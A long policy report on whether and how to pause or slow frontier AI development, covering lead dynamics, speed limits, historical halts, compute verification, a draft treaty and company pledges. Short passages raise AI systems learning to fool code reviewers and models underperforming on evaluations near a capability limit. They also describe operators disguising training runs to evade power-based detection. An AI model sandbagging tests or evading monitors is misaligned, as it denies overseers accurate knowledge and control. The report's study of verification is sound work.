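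Companies can also wait for an incident before pausing, but then the pause comes after the damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced his company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A late pause probably gains the most from each month, since the models are more informative and the AI help is better. But it also leaves the least room for delay, so it is a reasonable plan only if the parties have agreed the terms beforehand and can start within weeks. Otherwise, an earlier pause is safer, though less productive.

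### Stopping alone

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival and stops alone for five. If the rival maintains its pace, it draws level after three months and is two months ahead when the company resumes. The rival's models are then about 1.3 times as capable on the chosen measure if capability doubles every six months, and four times as capable if it doubles every month. Ord makes the same point, that a faster loop turns any gap of a few months into a larger difference in capability. Anthropic warns that if a slowdown merely lets the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe.

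A lead can last longer than it first appears, because a follower gets part of its progress by learning from the leader, and that source dries up as the gap closes. For constant speeds, Gan's equations imply that a leader who stops stays ahead for

catch-up time = −ln(1 − δ · lead) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. With δ at about 13%, a six-month lead lasts 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate for the leading country and its closest rival. A three-month lead lasts only 3.8 months, because a rival that close makes most of its progress through its own research.

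In *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's latest essay, Parekh (2026) believes that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Gan's estimate of diffusion is roughly right, one US company could stop for a few months before losing its place, and all of them together could stop for about a year.

Chips that accumulate during a pause reduce this room. In Gan's scenario, if both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes immediately, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumes after two years, it needs 5.7 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months even if it resumed immediately.

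A leader that is overtaken during a pause can regain the lead. When Gan's leader pauses for three years and then resumes, it still reaches the final milestone first, because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from and does its own research at 13% of the leader's pace. Two companies with similar staff and hardware would have closer research speeds, so one that lost the lead would have more trouble regaining it.

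Two countries can each have an incentive to keep advancing AI even if both would prefer a joint pause to a race. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and its rival gets 3.2, so each gains by advancing whatever the other does. IGP objects to a global pause on the basis of the same incentive, and adds that an effective pause would involve systematic surveillance of computing worldwide. Leo Gao of OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion from the competition and argues that companies must coordinate a slowdown to survive.

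The argument that pausing gives up the lead applies fully only to pauses longer than the lead. Anthropic recently postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That delay is a real setback, but it is shorter than a three-month lead. The argument also assumes that the leader would be more careful than whoever replaced it. Any leading company benefits from claiming this, so outsiders should ask for evidence.

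### A halt or a speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours speed limits, and Anthropic has adopted one. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei proposes legislating a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh notes that safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait, which gives them a two-week head start.

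A waiting period delays a company by less than its full length, because staff keep working with the previous model and lose only the extra speed the new one would have brought. A 14-day wait sets the company back a little over a day if the new model makes research 10% faster, and a week if it doubles the pace. The same wait therefore causes a longer delay as the self-improvement loop gets stronger, without anyone needing to detect the change.

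The wait also sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, the time for one round of the loop. With a 14-day wait, no chain of models can complete more than 26 rounds a year. The maximum falls to about six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. This rules out a mathematical singularity, but each round could still bring a large gain. A two-week wait limits a runaway loop but does almost nothing to slow ordinary progress, since in Gan's scenario companies would have to do their research with models 21 months old to delay development by a year.

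A halt and a stricter speed limit can lead to the same level of capability but with different timing. Suppose capability would double every month if unrestrained. A six-month halt followed by six months without limits produces 64-fold growth over the year, all of it in the second half, even without an overhang. A rule that allows one doubling every two months produces the same growth but spreads it evenly over the year.

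The halt suits work on a fixed target, such as patching software against attacks current models can carry out. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new levels of capability. The speed limit suits work that depends on watching how behaviour changes between successive models, because researchers get several intermediate models to study.

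A company or country is also much less likely to lose its lead by slowing down than by stopping. In Gan's scenario, the leader normally gives half its compute to capability research. It could cut that share to about 0.9% and the follower would still never overtake it, although the gap would shrink. This result depends on the follower being weak at its own research. A company with a strong rival would have to move much faster to stay ahead.

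Speed limits also have weaknesses. A rule about frontier models has to define when a model is new, and a company could avoid the rule by making many upgrades, each too small to count as a new model. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours. This would be harder under a general halt because any exception would be obvious.

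### What people have to achieve in the time

Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. Slower development alone reduces neither danger, and it increases the first because it spreads the same advances over more months of use. A pause helps only if people learn enough during it to make later models safer.

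His equations show how much depends on this. The table gives the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario, assuming that compute does not grow during the pause and that development then follows its original schedule.

| What happens during the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Nobody learns anything useful | 76% |
| All compute goes to customers | 57% |
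| Safety research continues with its usual 5% of compute | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the compute freed from capability research | 15% |

Gan fitted the second-to-last row to the AI Futures Project's judgement, and the other rows follow from his assumptions about how research responds to compute. The exact percentages are not very reliable. The comparison between rows is more useful because it shows that pauses of the same length have very different effects depending on how companies use the freed compute. A rule that only forbids capability research would allow the outcomes in which a pause has less effect.

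Anthropic reports that its six-week delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. This work is useful, and better security makes a model harder to steal, but the number of fixes does not show whether the company can oversee its next model any better than the last. The company could test this by checking whether monitoring catches a larger share of deliberately planted misbehaviour after the delay than before it.

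What one developer learns about safety may also fail to protect people from the next developer's AI. In Gan's two-country model, a 24-month pause by both sides reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7% if the danger ends once the first country develops its AI safely. If the other country then continues with its own weaker safety practices, the chance is 79%. Safety methods that rivals can and do adopt are therefore far more useful than methods that stay within one company.

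Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so nobody can say in advance how long a pause needs to be. In one of Gan's examples, the most advanced model poses 57 times the risk that a fixed monthly limit allows. Reducing the risk to that limit takes at least 17 months, even with all compute in safety research. The schedule allows 30 months in total, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay before a rival catches up. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the safety work alone takes more than 34 months, and no arrangement of the pause can meet both the limit and the deadline.

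## How long it takes to set up a pause and check compliance

The calculations so far mostly took the start date of a pause as given, but someone first has to propose the pause, win the others over, write the terms and find a way to check compliance. Scientists and governments have halted dangerous work several times since the 1950s, and the dates of those halts show how long each step can take. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draw on dozens of such precedents to draft a treaty that would stop the development of AI far more capable than people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for a halt.

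### Two halts in biology

In June 1973, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire learned that colleagues could join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. They feared that someone might create a new pathogen by accident, and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into it. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or genes from animal viruses. The halt lasted seven months, until about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. They kept a ban on the riskiest ones, including the cloning of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

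No breach of the halt is known, but nobody inspected laboratories. The field was small, and a scientist who broke the halt could not have published the results without admitting it. There were no formal rules until June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for research it funded. The following year, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and the public found out months later.

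In 2011, two teams made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work in January 2012. The halt was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In the summer of 2014, accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at US government laboratories renewed concern about such research. That October, about four months after the first accident, the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, 38 months later, when a new system for reviewing such projects was ready.

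NIH could enforce this pause from the first day because it held the grant records and funded the projects. It stopped about twenty projects and soon let some of them continue. The pause did not bind foreign or private funders, and people could disagree about which projects it covered. In 2016 NIH decided that it did not cover a bat coronavirus project with partners in Wuhan, a decision critics still dispute.

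Frontier AI companies lack both features that made these halts quick to start. They do not depend on a public funder, and they can profit from a discovery without publishing it.

### Nuclear tests and missiles

An American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 spread fallout over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and within weeks India's prime minister called for an end to testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing four and a half years later, around the opening of treaty talks on 31 October 1958, although the Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November. They had signed no agreement, and each side relied on its own instruments to check compliance. Those instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere but not small ones underground. Experts had proposed a network of about 170 monitoring stations on land, but nobody built it. By 1960 the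 talks were stuck on how many inspections a year to allow on Soviet territory, with the Americans wanting about 20 and the Soviets offering three.

The halt in nuclear testing lasted 34 months. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the US government considered permissible. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within two days. It set off dozens of bombs over the next two months, including the largest in history. It must have prepared for these tests during the halt, which did not forbid preparation.

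The three countries signed a partial test ban in 1963. Scher and colleagues note that it left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. NATO had offered talks on these missiles in December 1979, so agreement took eight years. The United States set up an inspection agency the month after the signing, and inspectors began work in July 1988, less than seven months after the signing. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. At the gates of former missile factories, inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes X-ray it, without entering the plant.

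Inspections under the INF Treaty ended after 13 years, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The tests had reportedly begun in 2008, so a violation that starts after inspections end can go unanswered for years. Anthropic cites the treaty as proof that countries can verify limits on complex technology, but adds that such regimes took decades to build. Most of that time went into reaching agreement and building trust. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed, they needed only months to set up inspections of objects as large as missiles.

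### The 2023 letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated eight days later, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

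No leading company paused in response. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but did not present this as compliance. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company in July. Governments responded with other measures. Seven companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House in July, and in Britain in November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI risks.

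Nobody could have checked compliance with the proposed six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much compute it had used, so outsiders did not know what the limit was. A company could also have trained a model in secret and released it after the pause ended.

| Halt | From warning to halt | Checks | How long it held | Why it ended |
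|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 13 months | none | 7 months | scientists agreed on precautions |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 4½ years | each side's own detectors | 34 months | Soviet Union resumed testing |
| INF missiles, 1987 | 8 years | inspections, 7 months after signing | 31 years | US withdrew, alleging a Russian breach |
| US virus funding, 2014 | 4 months | grant records, from the first day | 38 months | a review system replaced it |
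| AI training, 2023 | letter within 8 days | none | never began | |

The fast halts came from a single funder or a small scientific community, while halts between rival powers took years. An AI pause that included both the United States and China would be one of the slow ones.

### Finding the chips

Missiles are big and have only one use. In AI, the best thing to count instead is the specialised chip, which companies need by the thousand to train a frontier model. A common unit for counting these chips is the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia.

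New chips are easier to track because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms produce the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. China's own supply chain is growing, so tracking them all would require Chinese cooperation.

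Existing chips are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It could match only 15% of all the chips to a specific building, though it had looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips add to the problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

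Satellites can find the biggest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Small sites are also hard to spot in electricity records, because millions of businesses use as much power as the container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected if its owner is hiding it.

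Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but they may be unwilling to reveal what they know, and a government that wants to accuse a rival needs evidence it can show.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to determine whether the work done on them is permitted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this, each of which could in principle work alone. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

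The sensor method resembles a financial audit. The operator declares every job the chips have run. Inspectors rerun a sample of these jobs on machines they trust to check whether the results match. They then use the sensors to estimate the site's total computation. If the declared jobs account for only 70% of the total, the operator has to explain the other 30%.

Power readings can also reveal what kind of work a data centre is doing. In large training runs, the chips usually finish each step together and then exchange results, so power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can pick up this rhythm even when the operator disguises training as ordinary use of a finished model. After a day, the best disguise the researchers found escaped detection in about one run in seven, and it needed 93% more compute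 to get the same result. An operator who had to keep cheating this way for months would have a substantial chance of being caught.

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the policy research organisation RAND, think governments could eventually be confident in such checks, but expect that a determined state could currently get around the methods that depend on equipment. A pause that began tomorrow would have to rely mostly on people, such as inspectors, informants and spies. These methods need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many insiders know of a violation and how loyal they are.

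All these checks are easier for a halt than for a cap on the rate of progress. Inspectors enforcing a halt need to know only whether a large training run is under way. To enforce a cap, they would have to measure the rate of progress, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic but could not tell whether it had risen 1.3-fold or threefold.

### Research leaves few traces

Because methods can keep improving without large training runs, a lasting halt would also have to restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, but Scher is unsure how well they would work. Eight H100 GPUs are enough to develop about half of all innovations, and he knows of no method that could find every cluster that small.

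Scher sees three reasons why a ban might still work. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need a big cluster, where inspectors could review the training code for undeclared methods. Probably only tens of thousands of people worldwide can do the work, which is few enough to interview them and check where they are employed. And most people obey the law. Scher guesses, calling the figure speculative, that criminal penalties would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, methods that now double in efficiency every eight months would take at least six and a half years to double.

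That calculation counts human researchers. If AI can do the research, a pause becomes more urgent but also harder to check, because a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there is no staff to interview or to turn informant. *The Closing Window* explains why this change would be hard to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government also cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model, because the largest openly available ones take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

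Inspectors would have more ways to check compliance inside a known company. Scher suggests stationing auditors there full time, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI reviewer could scan all code and research notes and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the reviewer saw everything and that neither people nor the AI systems that wrote the code had learned to fool it.

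### A draft treaty with deadlines

Scher and colleagues set their limits in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model if it uses more than 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a registered and monitored facility.

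The draft also prohibits some research, including research on making general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train, and on training across scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. A technical body would decide which research is prohibited and could adjust the rules as the field changed.

The table combines the draft's timetable for registering chips with what satellites can see.

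| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Can satellites find it? | Deadline to register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | yes, unless well hidden | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | mostly | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | unreliably | day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | no | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | no | year 2 |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks while looking like a supermarket from above, so for clusters of this size the treaty depends on sales records, informants and inspections. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the plan for carrying it out allows up to two years for the smallest ones, which seems more realistic.

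Inspections of suspicious sites raise a more serious problem because the treaty's governing council must approve each one by consensus. Once it does, the country must open the site within 24 hours. The council's first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other with only its own intelligence services, as in 1958. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections per country each year, about the number the Americans failed to get from the Soviet Union. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to inspections that the target cannot refuse, but according to Scher no country has ever used it.

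Parts of the draft treaty are already out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that methods improve at least threefold a year, so a training run at their limit would now achieve what took more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations when they published it in November 2025. That is roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, which the limit was meant to exclude. The technical body could lower the limit, but the assumption that people can safely keep using existing models would be harder to fix. Scher and colleagues made it because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much. Judging by METR's findings at Anthropic, today's models can. A treaty signed now would have to control what such models work on, which the drafters consider much harder than detecting training.

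Most of the detailed work on enforcing a halt comes from MIRI, whose staff also wrote *The Closing Window* and Scher's study of research bans. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work outside MIRI, assume without testing that the draft's monitoring of known facilities is technically sufficient. Nobody has yet tested the whole system, even on a small scale.

### How long the checks can keep up

An agreement that works at first may still weaken over time. As chips accumulate during a pause, a country that cheats can catch up sooner. In Gan's model, its rival then has to monitor more closely, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause.

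With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement stops being worthwhile 19 months into the pause, once a secret project could catch up with the paused leader in less than about 6.9 months, down from 12 at the start. The agreement could last 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the two countries would have no reason to start it if monitoring cost twice as much. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses, has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than either period.

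The dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is more reliable. Growth in compute shortens the warning time, so a pause that also limits the production of new chips should last longer. The MIRI draft lets its council cap annual chip production for this reason. A cap would also reduce the overhang, but it would hurt chipmakers and everyone who wants more computing power for permitted uses.

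### Set-up time against the pace of AI

The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. Suppose two governments start with no preparation and negotiate a treaty in six months, which would be far faster than the nuclear powers managed. If ratification takes another six months, as it did for the INF Treaty, and registering the chips takes the 120 days in the MIRI draft, the checks would be in place after 16 months. The table compares this with two cases in which governments have done some of the work beforehand. Both of those cases assume that leaders can act without a new ratification vote.

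| Done in advance | Remaining steps | Total | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months to negotiate, 6 to ratify, 4 to register chips | 16 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| Terms agreed | 1 month to decide, 4 to register chips | 5 months | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Terms agreed, most chips registered | 1 month to decide, 10 days to finish registering | 1.3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |

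In the top row, AI that could handle a task of one working week when talks began could handle one of about 16 working weeks by the time anyone could check compliance with the pause. Negotiators would have to set treaty limits for systems nobody had studied yet. In the bottom row, the pause would apply to roughly the same models that had prompted it.

These times are for a pause with working checks. Leaders could stop sooner and check later, as the nuclear powers did in 1958 when they halted tests at the start of negotiations. The largest data centres are few, and governments know where most of them are, so the United States and China could send observers to them within days if both wanted to. Such a halt would cover the biggest training runs and little else. It would also be more fragile than the 1958 halt, because each side could detect a large nuclear explosion from abroad, whereas a training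 run in an undeclared building gives no comparable signal.

The political steps may take much longer than the table assumes. IGP once campaigned for a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It learned that the obstacle was rival states' refusal to commit to an institution that might take away an advantage, not a lack of knowledge about what to build. Verification research cannot remove that obstacle, but it can reduce one reason for refusing, the fear that the other side would cheat unnoticed.

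### What governments could build beforehand

A register of large chip clusters would save the most time, and each government could start one alone. Scher and colleagues want authorities to know the location of every domestic cluster above 1,000 H100s before a treaty takes effect. Manufacturers and distributors already have sales records for the past few years, and *The Closing Window* points out that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Finding the clusters will get harder as chips spread to more owners and countries, or if governments that expect a ban begin to stockpile chips.

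Work on equipment for checking compliance needs to start early because the engineering takes years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that security features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready within months. They hope that adapting chips already in use would take one to two years once the chips were registered. If capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Network devices and power sensors can work with existing chips, and companies could test them in their own data centres without waiting for a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend such pilots, as well as paying people to try to defeat the equipment.

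Governments could also train inspectors, set up a hotline between Washington and Beijing, and protect and reward people who report hidden projects. The rewards could be modeled on those of the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Inspections and research bans have to wait for an agreement, because foreign inspectors cannot enter a data centre until its government agrees, and a country that banned AI research unilaterally would mainly hold back its own laboratories. Officials could still settle the definitions and draft the legal text in advance. A government could use monitoring systems to spy on companies or suppress legitimate research, so Baker and colleagues would limit them to very large clusters and require several parties to approve any power to switch chips off remotely.

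Much of this would be useful even without a pause. The United States restricts chip exports to more than a dozen countries, partly because it cannot see what buyers do with the chips. If it could, American companies might be able to sell to customers they now have to turn away.

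## What AI companies have promised about slowing down

AI companies can slow down without waiting for a treaty, and the leading ones have said a lot about doing so since June 2026. They have mostly asked something of rivals or governments. They have committed to little themselves, and have actually stopped even less.

### Anthropic's conditional promise

In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the statement, told CNN that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that "at some point in the future we might want that option" (Quartz, 2026).

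Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers had a way to verify that others around the world had stopped or slowed, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. So someone must first build the verification system, and well-resourced companies in more than one country must then agree to stop on the same terms. According to an analysis from Fudan University, such an arrangement would need both the United States and China.

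Anthropic says a credible pause must specify a trigger, an end condition and an adjudicator, but it did not propose any of these. Because the statement uses "expect" rather than "will", Anthropic would have made a wrong forecast rather than broken a commitment if the conditions were met and it carried on. The conditions have not been met, so the statement has never required the company to stop anything. It did commit Anthropic to research on verification and to talks with policymakers and rivals.

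A firmer promise could help a lot. Suppose Gan's illustrative payoffs for two countries apply to two companies, and one company has credibly promised to stop if the other does. The other company then gains by stopping, because a joint pause is worth 2.5 to it and a race is worth 1.0. This works only if the second company believes the promise and knows what would count as stopping, so the missing terms would have to settle both.

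### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI capabilities. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. He was also alarmed by the July attack on Hugging Face. He thinks a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. Within six to twelve months, he wrote, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

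METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which supports his first reason, although the estimate has a wide range and AI's share of the speed-up is a guess. The attack is well documented, but the botnet forecast is his own judgement.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. It does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order.

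| Step | What it involves | Who committed to it in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how models are trained | Anthropic |
| Democratic coordination | AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | nobody |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance | nobody |

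The step that binds Anthropic lets outsiders watch the company but does not slow it down. Amodei calls it the key to verifying any later commitment and compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while evaluators invited by a company can only report what they find. The terms of their access can limit even that, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Employee-like access will be much more useful if evaluators can publish their findings.

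Anthropic has kept this promise at least in part. By the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei.

### The voluntary actions of November

The second part of Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, outlines legislation and describes steps Anthropic had taken on its own, including the pre-training delay and the 14-day wait described earlier. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up.

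These measures affect different parts of the self-improvement loop. Holding back a release keeps a model away from criminals and careless customers, but staff can still use it to build its successor. Delaying pre-training interrupts the loop, but only at one stage. Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would, at twice the old pace, produce as much progress as 92 weeks did before. The delay is therefore far too short to offset the acceleration that Amodei gives as his reason for slowing down.

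Amodei describes the actions as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until then, it can drop any of them without breaking a rule.

The June statement is also in tension with the new essay, in which Amodei rejects a pause in AI development. A company can want the option to pause without wanting to use it, but rivals now have less reason to rely on Anthropic's conditional promise. Amodei also made a new promise that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which nobody outside the company can check, rather than on what rivals do.

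Amodei justifies acting alone by arguing that good practice spreads, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one to safer practice and one to superintelligence, and he considers even its best practice badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. The 14-day wait will be a fair test of Amodei's theory, because companies can adopt it with little sacrifice and outsiders can see which ones do.

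### How rivals answered

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, both responded favourably to the September essay. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, took the replies as a sign that the call for a global slowdown was gaining traction. However, praising an essay does not commit a company to slowing down. Musk also signed the 2023 letter shortly before announcing a new AI company.

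At a staff meeting, Altman had already raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. Demand for its GPT-6 Astra model was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position gives up less by postponing a training run, since it can sell the computing power instead.

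OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made the most specific proposal. He was calling for slower development by 11 September, as Cawley (2026), in *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*, reported. In November he suggested industry-wide limits, the ones tied to milestones in understanding and monitoring AI, and proposed perplexity as the shared measure of how capable a model is, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

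perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, so a company can forecast when it will reach a limit. But post-training and better tools can make a model far more capable without improving its prediction of text, so a limit on perplexity alone would let much of the self-improvement loop continue. Companies normally want high scores, but a company close to the limit would benefit if its model looked worse than it was, so someone else would have to run the test.

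On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement. They want to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their pledge that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They think every frontier company should be willing to make the same pledge.

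That pledge sets an upper limit but doesn't restrict how fast OpenAI approaches it. The same statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. The pledge also includes no number, so nobody could yet show that OpenAI had broken it.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued for developing AI quickly. In a podcast interview in January 2026, well before Amodei's essay, he complained that talk of doom frightens people away from the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. His argument is sound for faults that customers notice and will pay to have fixed, such as false answers, but weaker for faults that a more capable model is better at hiding. Nvidia would lose sales if companies trained fewer models.

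### Whether the motive matters

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay. Karpf points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Rules that keep companies in their current positions benefit the leader. Fudan University's analysts similarly see the June proposal as part of a longer effort by Anthropic to position itself in defence, cybersecurity and public policy.

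The argument for slowing down may still be right, and anyone can weigh some of the evidence for it without trusting Amodei. Outside investigators examined the records of the Hugging Face attack, which happened at a competitor, and METR took no payment for its estimate of Anthropic's pace. Motive matters more for claims that only Anthropic can check, such as how much a delay cost it or how safe an unreleased model is.

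The timing of the announcements also gives a little evidence about motive. If the warnings were meant to sell shares, they would probably fade after the sale. Amodei repeated his concern when the company went public in November, and set out the training delay and the release pause afterward. But a six-week delay carries little risk for a company whose lead may be a few months.

Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and asks why the industry should then police itself. This objection would stand even if Amodei were entirely sincere. On that view, a stronger case for slowing down makes it less sensible to leave the decision to the companies.

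### What the companies' own rules require

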